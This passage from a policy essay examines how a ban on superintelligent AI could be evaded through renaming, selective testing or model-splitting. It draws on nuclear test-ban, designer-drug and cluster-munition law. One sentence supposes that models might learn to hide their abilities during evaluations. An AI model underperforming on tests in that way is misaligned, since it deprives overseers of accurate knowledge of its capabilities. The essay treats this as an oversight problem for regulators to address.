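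A developer might avoid any test whose result would carry the stigma. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, an executive who never ordered the test could more easily deny being reckless than one who had read the results. US patent law creates a similar incentive. A company that knowingly infringes a patent may have to pay triple damages, so some lawyers tell engineers not to read competitors' patents. A developer that must run a test could also give the model few tools and little time, then truthfully publish the low score.

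Developers could also report by product. A company might publish separate results for a legal assistant, a programming tool and a tutor that all run on the same model. Even if every figure were correct, readers would not learn that a single model did all three jobs.

Outsiders would find it harder to compare companies' AI systems if the companies stopped using the same terms. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task at which models should succeed 80 per cent of the time, based on benchmarks, with the length OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The benchmark figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Another reason for the gap is that a company's own tasks are messier than test questions, so the two kinds of figure don't quite measure the same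 thing. People can debate this only because the benchmarks and the companies both use task length. If OpenAI had reported "workflow completion" and Google "assistant reach", few readers would have thought to compare the figures.

Outsiders would probably lose the most information if companies kept their strongest models internal. The Sanders–Casar bill covers internal use, but a violation is much easier to find once thousands of customers are using the model and posting what it does. METR could place Anthropic's unreleased models on a timeline because the company told it when most employees had got access to each. Without that information, the public record would have stopped at the last launch.

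The fifth effect is on staff. Suppose Northlight, the imaginary company whose system Quill does most of its AI research, calls Quill a "workflow tool" in every internal document. An engineer who works on one part of Quill may never realise it is part of what people are trying to ban, and a lawyer who searches the company's email for "superintelligence" will find nothing. The CIA's bland vocabulary probably had a similar effect on officials who read about "the waterboard". Engineers are not easily fooled about what their own system can do, so the missing name is more likely to hinder people at the edge of a project, such as accountants and new board members, than those at its centre.

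### What silence would tell outsiders

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much could depend on the willingness to disclose. Suppose that 30 per cent of developers have the forbidden ability, that a share *d* of these disclose it, and that developers without the ability say nothing. The chance that a silent developer has it is then

0.3(1 − *d*) / [0.3(1 − *d*) + 0.7].

| | 80 per cent disclose | 10 per cent disclose |
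|---|---|---|
| Developers with the ability, out of 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Of these, how many disclose | 24 | 3 |
| Of these, how many stay silent | 6 | 27 |
| All silent developers | 76 | 97 |
| Chance that a silent developer has the ability | 6/76, about 8 per cent | 27/97, about 28 per cent |

Before any developer says anything, an outsider should put the chance that each one has the ability at 30 per cent. If most developers with the ability disclose it, a developer's silence is reassuring, because it lowers that chance to 8 per cent. If hardly any disclose it, silence lowers the chance only to 28 per cent, and the outsider learns almost nothing.

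In practice the outsider would not know *d* either. One would expect about three disclosures if 30 developers had the ability and 10 per cent admitted it, but also if only four had it and 80 per cent admitted it. Someone who can only count announcements can't tell whether the taboo has stopped most of the disclosure or most of the activity. Supporters of a ban would point to the small number as a success.

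The assumption that developers without the ability stay silent is more realistic under a taboo than it is now, when companies gain by exaggerating what their systems can do. The few admissions still made under a taboo would therefore be easier to believe.

### Accusers, inspectors and staff

The calculation leaves out everyone who might find out without the developer's help. People rarely investigate conduct that nobody minds. The taboo on chemical weapons is a large part of why an international body exists to test soil from a Ukrainian trench for CS. A taboo could lead to investigations of AI developers too. Mowshowitz has already endorsed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence behind METR's report, and a subpoena would apply regardless of what the company calls its models.

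In the example with low disclosure, however, 27 developers hide the ability. Investigators would have to expose 21 of them, or about 78 per cent, to leave outsiders as well informed as they were when 80 per cent disclosed. Journalists and campaigners working from leaks are unlikely to expose that many, but a law that required every large developer to submit to the same tests might.

Employees are the most likely source of leaks, and some of them now have legal protection. California's SB 53 covers employees who work on the most serious safety risks at companies developing frontier models. Their employer may not punish them for reporting to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.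 Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

Avoiding the word "superintelligence" does little harm here, because the Californian law never uses it. The law defines a catastrophic risk mainly by its possible results, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident, together with the kind of conduct that would cause them. The protection does not cover going to a newspaper, and it applies only to reports of danger or lawbreaking. An engineer who reported only that a system had overtaken every human researcher, without evidence of either, might not qualify, although this is exactly what supporters of a ban would want to know. The attorney general's first anonymised summary of such reports is not due until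 2027, so there is no public evidence yet of how often staff use the protection.

Mandatory reporting could matter more than whistleblowing, because it makes failing to report a violation. Delaney and colleagues identify SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the main legal frameworks for risks from internal use. Under SB 53, the largest developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Relabelling a model does not remove this duty. But developers choose the tests, so they have some room to avoid learning things they would rather not know.

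A rule could close that gap by naming the tests and requiring companies to file the scores. It would then depend on the tests being good enough, and at present even extensive access leaves a lot of doubt. After METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's data, its team would not have been surprised if the company's rate of progress had been either 1.3 times or three times the old rate. A legal limit of twice the old rate falls between those figures, so even an honest company might not know whether it had exceeded the limit.

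### When the authorities keep quiet

Reports to a government don't necessarily reach the public. California exempts the filings under SB 53 from its public records law, partly to protect trade secrets and security. A government might also stay silent because it wants the taboo to survive.

Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations often strengthens a rule but can also weaken it. Publicity lets others punish the violator and reassures those who comply that they would hear of any cheating. But a state that learns how many others break the rule may conclude that breaking it is less disgraceful than it had thought, which Carnegie and Carson call the pessimism mechanism. In the threat mechanism, a state learns that a particular rival has broken the rule, feels endangered, and breaks the rule to defend itself.

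They then model a well-informed state that wants a rule to hold and discovers a violation. If the state has enough leverage to make the violator stop, it gains by publishing what it knows. Otherwise, publicity may only produce more violators, so it gains by hiding the evidence. Declassified records of American policy on nuclear weapons fit this pattern. US leaders shared what they knew of other countries' weapons programmes when they thought pressure could work, and obscured it when they thought a programme was irreversible and would lead others to follow.

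The evidence concerns nuclear weapons, and applying it to AI is a guess, but both mechanisms could plausibly work there too. News that five laboratories had secretly built superintelligent systems would make a sixth less ashamed of trying. It would also frighten the sixth laboratory and the governments of countries without such systems. Carnegie and Carson think rules may be most fragile when they are new, as a taboo on superintelligence would be. They also point out that publicity changes little if everyone already assumes cheating is common, as many people in the AI industry probably would.

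A government that found a forbidden system in its own country and could shut it down would have good reason to announce it as a warning to others. If it found one abroad, beyond its reach, it might say nothing and hope nobody else noticed. Carnegie and Carson warn that frequent concealment can undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rule. The public would then be in much the same position as in the low-disclosure calculation, except that both the developers and a regulator would know the answer.

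## Which rules have withstood renaming?

Some drafters have expected people to rename what they were doing, and have tried to write rules that would still apply under a new name. The results are best documented for nuclear tests, synthetic drugs and cluster bombs. In all three fields the rules held up fairly well against renaming, and people who wanted to carry on mostly stayed outside the rule or broke it in secret instead.

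### "Any other nuclear explosion"

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. A State Department cable sent that day, Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), records that India agreed in 1956 to use the water for peaceful purposes, and that Washington warned India in 1970 that it would not count explosives as peaceful.

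The US State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research had predicted that India would probably argue that a "peaceful" nuclear device was consistent with its supply agreements. The argument had some basis, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tried using nuclear explosions for engineering. But a device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and the builder learns the same things from testing it whatever its stated purpose.

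Diplomats already had wording that would have dealt with this. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion". Its negotiators had added those words to stop governments from passing off weapons tests as peaceful, according to an official American analysis reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I*. But the treaty applied only in the air, in space and under water, and India, which had joined it, tested underground.

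The countries that sold nuclear technology responded first. Henry Kissinger's State Department brought seven of them together in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* describes the American proposal, under which countries without nuclear weapons would get no peaceful nuclear explosives and sellers would require international inspections. Buyers also had to promise not to use what they bought for any explosion, whatever they called it. George Vest, one of Kissinger's officials, judged that the guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a country from developing the technology on its own. The guidelines were also voluntary, and the group later made an exception for India.

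A full ban came only with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated from 1994 to 1996. China wanted the treaty to allow peaceful explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country short of energy and minerals could not permanently give up a promising technology. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations, describes a compromise that Iran proposed. It would have let four fifths of the members approve a particular explosion if its peaceful benefits were real and inspectors verified its purpose. Several delegations liked the idea because they thought nobody would meet the conditions.

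Campaigners persuaded them that even an exemption nobody could use would do harm. Weapons laboratories could set up teams to design an explosion with no military benefit, and do years of bomb research under that heading. India meanwhile proposed extending the right to any member that had already conducted a peaceful explosion. India itself would have qualified, because it had excused its own earlier explosion as peaceful. China eventually accepted a clause that lets a review conference reconsider the matter. Every member present would have to agree, and the treaty would then need an amendment.

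The nuclear powers also gave up trying to agree on how small an explosion had to be to be legal. According to the Acronym Institute, China rejected an American definition under which "zero" meant the force of four pounds of explosive. In August 1995, France and then the United States endorsed a true zero. But the treaty does not define an explosion, and governments may still prepare for a test or do experiments with plutonium that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States announced a series of these during the negotiations, which annoyed several delegations.

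Calling a nuclear test peaceful is no longer a defence under this treaty. But the treaty is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. Tonga became the 179th country to ratify in July 2026 (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*). The United States, Russia and China are among the nuclear-armed states that refuse to ratify (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). India never signed, and when it tested again in 1998, it said openly that it was testing weapons.

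The current disputes are about whether nuclear tests took place. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, and both deny it. Such disputes are easier to settle than disputes about what an explosion was for, at least for larger explosions. In 2006, when the test-ban treaty's monitoring network was only 60 per cent complete, 20 of its stations detected a small North Korean test.

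### Drugs sold as bath salts

A chemist can change a few atoms of a banned drug and produce a substance that no law lists. In 1986 the US Congress responded with the Analogue Act, which bans substances whose structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two strictest lists and whose actual or advertised effects are also similar. The ban applies only "to the extent intended for human consumption".

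That last condition kept the law from covering industrial chemicals, but it also gave sellers a loophole. About 15 years ago, shops began selling stimulants as "bath salts" or "plant food" in packets marked "not intended for human consumption". The Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Drugs* describes the marking as an attempt to get round the act.

Congress responded in 2018 by listing what a court may consider when deciding what a substance was for, so the label can no longer settle the question by itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Treatment of controlled substance analogues*, the court can ask whether the substance works for the purpose on the label and whether its price is normal for such a product. Thirty dollars for half a gram, for example, would be a high price for something to put in the bath.

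The phrase "substantially similar" has caused more trouble. Brisson (2020), in *Ending the Creation of "Legal" Synthetic Drugs*, objects that it makes jurors choose between experts who disagree about chemistry, while manufacturers switch to new molecules. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could ban new substances by name without a trial, and it temporarily banned 37 between 2002 and early 2016, but only after people had started taking each one.

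In February 2018 the DEA banned every substance that a chemist could derive from the opioid fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change to the molecule. The ban covered thousands of chemicals, most of which nobody had studied. Congress made it permanent in July 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains that the government may publish a list of the covered chemicals, but that leaving one off doesn't make it legal.

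The official evidence is mildly encouraging. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), an evaluation for Congress, found that law enforcement came across fewer fentanyl variants that were not already banned by name, though GAO did not establish why. Variants' share of federal sentences for trafficking fentanyl or its variants also fell, from about 12 per cent in the 2019 budget year to about 9 per cent in 2024. The number of people sentenced for trafficking variants rose from 126 to 348, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*, but sentences for trafficking fentanyl itself rose faster, from 895 to 3,639. The falling share is what one would expect if the ban had removed the advantage of inventing a variant, but it is weak evidence, since sentences also depend on what the police look for. It also doesn't measure lives saved, and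 the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the class ban, argues that the ban has not reduced overdose deaths.

The ban also covers inactive substances that have the forbidden chemical structure, and it misses dangerous opioids that don't. A 2019 proposal would have defined the class by its effect on a receptor in the body, which would have covered those opioids but also morphine. Drafters of AI laws face the same choice between defining a system by how it is made, as a computing limit does, and defining it by what it can do.

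### Britain's blanket ban

Britain went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply for human consumption of anything that can produce a psychoactive effect, apart from exempt substances such as alcohol, caffeine and medicines. The government wanted to end the game of "cat and mouse" with chemists. Under this law, they gain nothing by changing a molecule if the result still affects the mind.

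The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that the open trade had largely ended. Police identified 332 shops that had closed or stopped selling the drugs, and use among adults fell considerably, mainly among people aged 16 to 24. Use did not fall measurably among children or in prisons. Street dealers became the main source, particularly for synthetic cannabis, and the drugs they sold were stronger, though potency was rising in other countries too. Because the ban applied to the whole country at once, the review had no comparison group.

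New substances also kept appearing. The Home Office suggested that chemists still had a reason to invent them, because Britain's older drug law punishes named drugs more severely than the 2016 act punishes everything else. A blanket rule may therefore still leave people with a reason to evade a narrower rule that carries harsher penalties. Alternatively, chemists may have been trying to evade other countries' laws.

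The Act's definition of a psychoactive substance held up. Defendants argued in court that laughing gas was an exempt medicine and that synthetic cannabis had not been shown to be psychoactive, and they lost every time. The Home Office knew of no harm to exempt activities and had not needed to change the list of exemptions. In *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), the drug policy group Transform called the results an extensive failure, mostly because of the street trade and the new drugs. That is too harsh a verdict on the definition, since the remaining dealers were breaking the law rather than getting around its wording.

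### Exemptions that an inspector can check

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans bombs and shells that scatter small explosive charges. These weapons hit everything over a wide area, and the charges that fail to explode can kill people years later. Some governments wanted to keep shells that release two or three charges with sensors for finding tanks. The text, which the United Nations publishes, excludes such a weapon only if it has all of these features:

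- fewer than ten explosive charges
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each charge
- charges that each detect and attack a single target
- an electronic mechanism that destroys a charge that has not gone off
- an electronic feature that makes a charge harmless if that mechanism fails

An inspector can count and weigh the charges, and an engineer can take one apart to check for the other required features. The smoke exclusion in the protocol on incendiary weapons depends on what a shell's designer mainly intended. The Convention on Cluster Munitions also has a few exclusions of this older kind, based on intent, such as the one for munitions designed to release flares or smoke.

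The drafters used "all" to define what to allow, so every extra feature lets fewer weapons escape the ban. China also joined five features with "all" in its definition of autonomous weapons, but it was defining what to ban, so extra features had the opposite effect. A manufacturer could aim just inside the drafters' limits, with nine charges of 4.1 kilograms each, but it would still have to fit the sensors and safety devices, and would end up with roughly the weapon the drafters had decided to tolerate.

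These tests are weak because they apply to a weapon's design, while the drafters cared about results. The treaty requires a self-destruct mechanism but sets no standard for how often it has to work. In Lebanon in 2006, Israeli bomblets with such mechanisms had left many more duds than their makers' trials suggested. But the drafters included the purpose of the exclusion in its text, which is to avoid area effects and unexploded charges, so a court could refuse to count a mechanism that usually failed.

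Countries that want cluster munitions have had to say so, by staying out of the Convention on Cluster Munitions or leaving it. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Lithuania, which feared a Russian attack, left in March 2025. The treaty lost a member, as the whaling convention did when Japan left, but Lithuania's decision was plain to everyone.

### A general purpose criterion for AI

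An AI law could copy the rule for toxic chemicals by allowing people to run a very capable system only for a permitted purpose, and only with abilities, tools and access that fit that purpose.

Suppose a company called Northlight registers Quill, its AI research system, as a "workflow tool" for its accounts department. An inspector finds that Quill can use 40,000 chips and edit the training code of the company's next model. No accounts department needs that access, so the inspector can object without deciding whether Quill is superintelligent, and the bland name doesn't help Northlight.

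But most uses of a general model need only a small part of what it can do. A hospital that uses one to write discharge letters also has a system that could write malware. To avoid banning the hospital's use, the rule would have to apply mainly to what people connect to a model and let it do. That would make it much weaker against a developer, who can say that a research laboratory needs all of a model's abilities. Everyone would also have to trust the officials who list the permitted purposes. If they listed "research" without conditions, they would repeat the mistake in the whaling convention.

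Drafters could instead copy the test-ban treaty and ban an activity whatever its purpose, for example by forbidding AI to design its successors unsupervised. Developers then couldn't avoid the ban by calling their work research. But peaceful nuclear explosions were easy to give up, since the two countries that had tried them found few economic benefits. Automated research might be worth a great deal, and the pressure for an exemption would be much stronger than the pressure China applied in Geneva.

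### Lists that experts can update

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps lists of goods that a country would need to build a nuclear bomb. The original list covered only equipment made specifically for nuclear use. In 1992, after discovering how close Iraq had come to a weapon, members added ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. In 1994 they added a general principle that a supplier should approve a sale only if satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever the other guidelines allow. So the group could update its rules, but it made at least the 1992 addition only after a serious failure.

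The Sanders–Casar bill lists precursors of superintelligence in the statute itself. Sanders and Casar also want a board of independent experts to advise the new AI department. Congress could let such a board change the list. If evaluators found that models had learned to hide their abilities during tests, the board could add that behavior within weeks, and a company could not defend itself by pointing out that Congress hadn't foreseen it.

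A list like this would wrongly restrict people who need a dangerous ability for protection, such as firms that break into clients' networks to find weak points, or vaccine laboratories that study how viruses spread. The board would have to write exceptions for them and remove entries that turned out to be harmless. The DEA's temporary drug bans are a good model because they lapse after two years, or three with an extension, unless somebody makes them permanent. Congress set a bad example with the fentanyl ban, which has no fast way to remove a harmless chemical.

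The public would have to trust the experts, many of whom have worked for the companies that build these systems. In the 1970s French diplomats worried that the nuclear suppliers would look like a cartel of countries that already had the technology. A small AI developer could likewise call a board a cartel if its members came from the developer's largest rivals.

### Clauses against circumvention

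A circumvention clause punishes arrangements that keep to the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. According to its sponsors' summary, the Sanders–Casar bill would penalise attempts to "violate or circumvent" its prohibitions, with prison for people and what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Such a clause could apply to Northlight if it divided Quill into three connected models to stay below a limit, or if it deliberately left Quill bad at negotiating.

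The clause could also apply to a company for obeying the law. A driver who slows to 29 miles an hour in a 30 zone is complying with the limit as intended. A developer that trains a smaller model because of a computing limit may be doing the same, and an airline may use three small models because they are cheaper than one large one.

The drug statute suggests a way to tell these cases apart, because its questions about price and usefulness test whether the cover story makes sense. A court could ask whether Northlight would have divided Quill if there had been no ban. If the divided version costs twice as much to run, its engineers complained, and only the lawyers wanted it, Northlight will struggle to justify the division. If the divided version is cheaper, Northlight has a good defense, but the system may be just as dangerous. A circumvention clause is therefore much better for finding bad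 motives than for finding dangerous machines, so evaluators would still have to test the three models together.

Prosecutors would need internal emails to prove motive, and would depend heavily on employees willing to talk. A clause can also cover those who help someone else break the rule. The test-ban treaty forbids its members to cause, encourage or take part in anyone's nuclear explosion, which would cover a government that gave a company the money and technology for one. The equivalent in AI might be a cloud provider that rents out chips knowing what the customer plans to do with them.

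### A panel instead of the developer

OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. Under a ban with prison terms, he would have had good reason to deny that it could qualify.

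An independent panel would take that decision away from the company. It could also be more consistent than juries, which may decide differently about the same molecule. If the panel published its reasons, the next developer could compare its system with earlier cases before training it. Over the years, these rulings could make a loose definition more precise.

Its mistakes would matter because forbidden systems would probably be rare. Suppose a panel reviews 200 systems, of which two are forbidden, and it judges 95 per cent of each kind correctly. On average it would rightly flag 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 systems and wrongly flag 0.05 × 198 = 9.9. The chance that a flagged system is really forbidden is then

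1.9 / (1.9 + 9.9) ≈ 0.16.

About five in six of the flagged developers would have done nothing wrong, so a first finding should lead to a longer examination by different people before any prosecution.

The panel would need the authority to demand the developer's best model and internal records. People would also have to trust whoever appoints the members. A president who wanted to encourage superintelligence could leave the ban in place and appoint members who would never classify a system as superintelligent.

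### The danger of arbitrary power

All four tools leave somebody to decide hard cases, and critics can reasonably say that this gives regulators arbitrary power. An official could approve a friendly company's system and delay a rival's. Researchers who can't tell where the line is may also avoid useful work near it, and this loss is hard to measure because there is no record of projects they didn't start.

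The drug laws give this objection some support. Researchers told GAO they had trouble with the rules for studying the most strictly controlled drugs, including slow approvals. The DEA had approved all 28 who applied to study the fentanyl family, but that figure leaves out anyone who was put off applying. Defence lawyers and civil rights groups worried about long sentences for substances that might be harmless. Congress accepted part of the complaint and simplified research permits in the 2025 law that made the ban permanent.

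Supporters of flexible rules can rightly point out that rigid ones also give somebody arbitrary power. When a definition has a known gap, the developer's lawyers decide whether the public is protected, and nobody can appeal their decision. But this doesn't help a researcher who fears prison under a flexible rule.

A better reply is to separate the flexible definition from the severe penalty. The broad rule would only require a developer to notify the regulator, submit to tests and pause if told to. Prison would be possible only for someone who carried on after receiving a written ruling about that system, with reasons and a right to appeal. An official's mistake could then delay a company and lose it money, but could not make an engineer a criminal retroactively. The US Supreme Court went some way towards this in 2015, in the case of Stephen McFadden, who had sold bath salts marked as not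 for human consumption. It held that prosecutors must prove a seller knew that the substance was controlled, or knew the features that made it controlled, and said that this requirement eased concerns about vagueness.

Under this arrangement, the developer would have to stop work while the panel decided, because supporters of a ban fear irreversible harm. Some harmless projects would fall months behind companies in countries without such a rule. How much delay is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and better drafting of the rule can't settle that.
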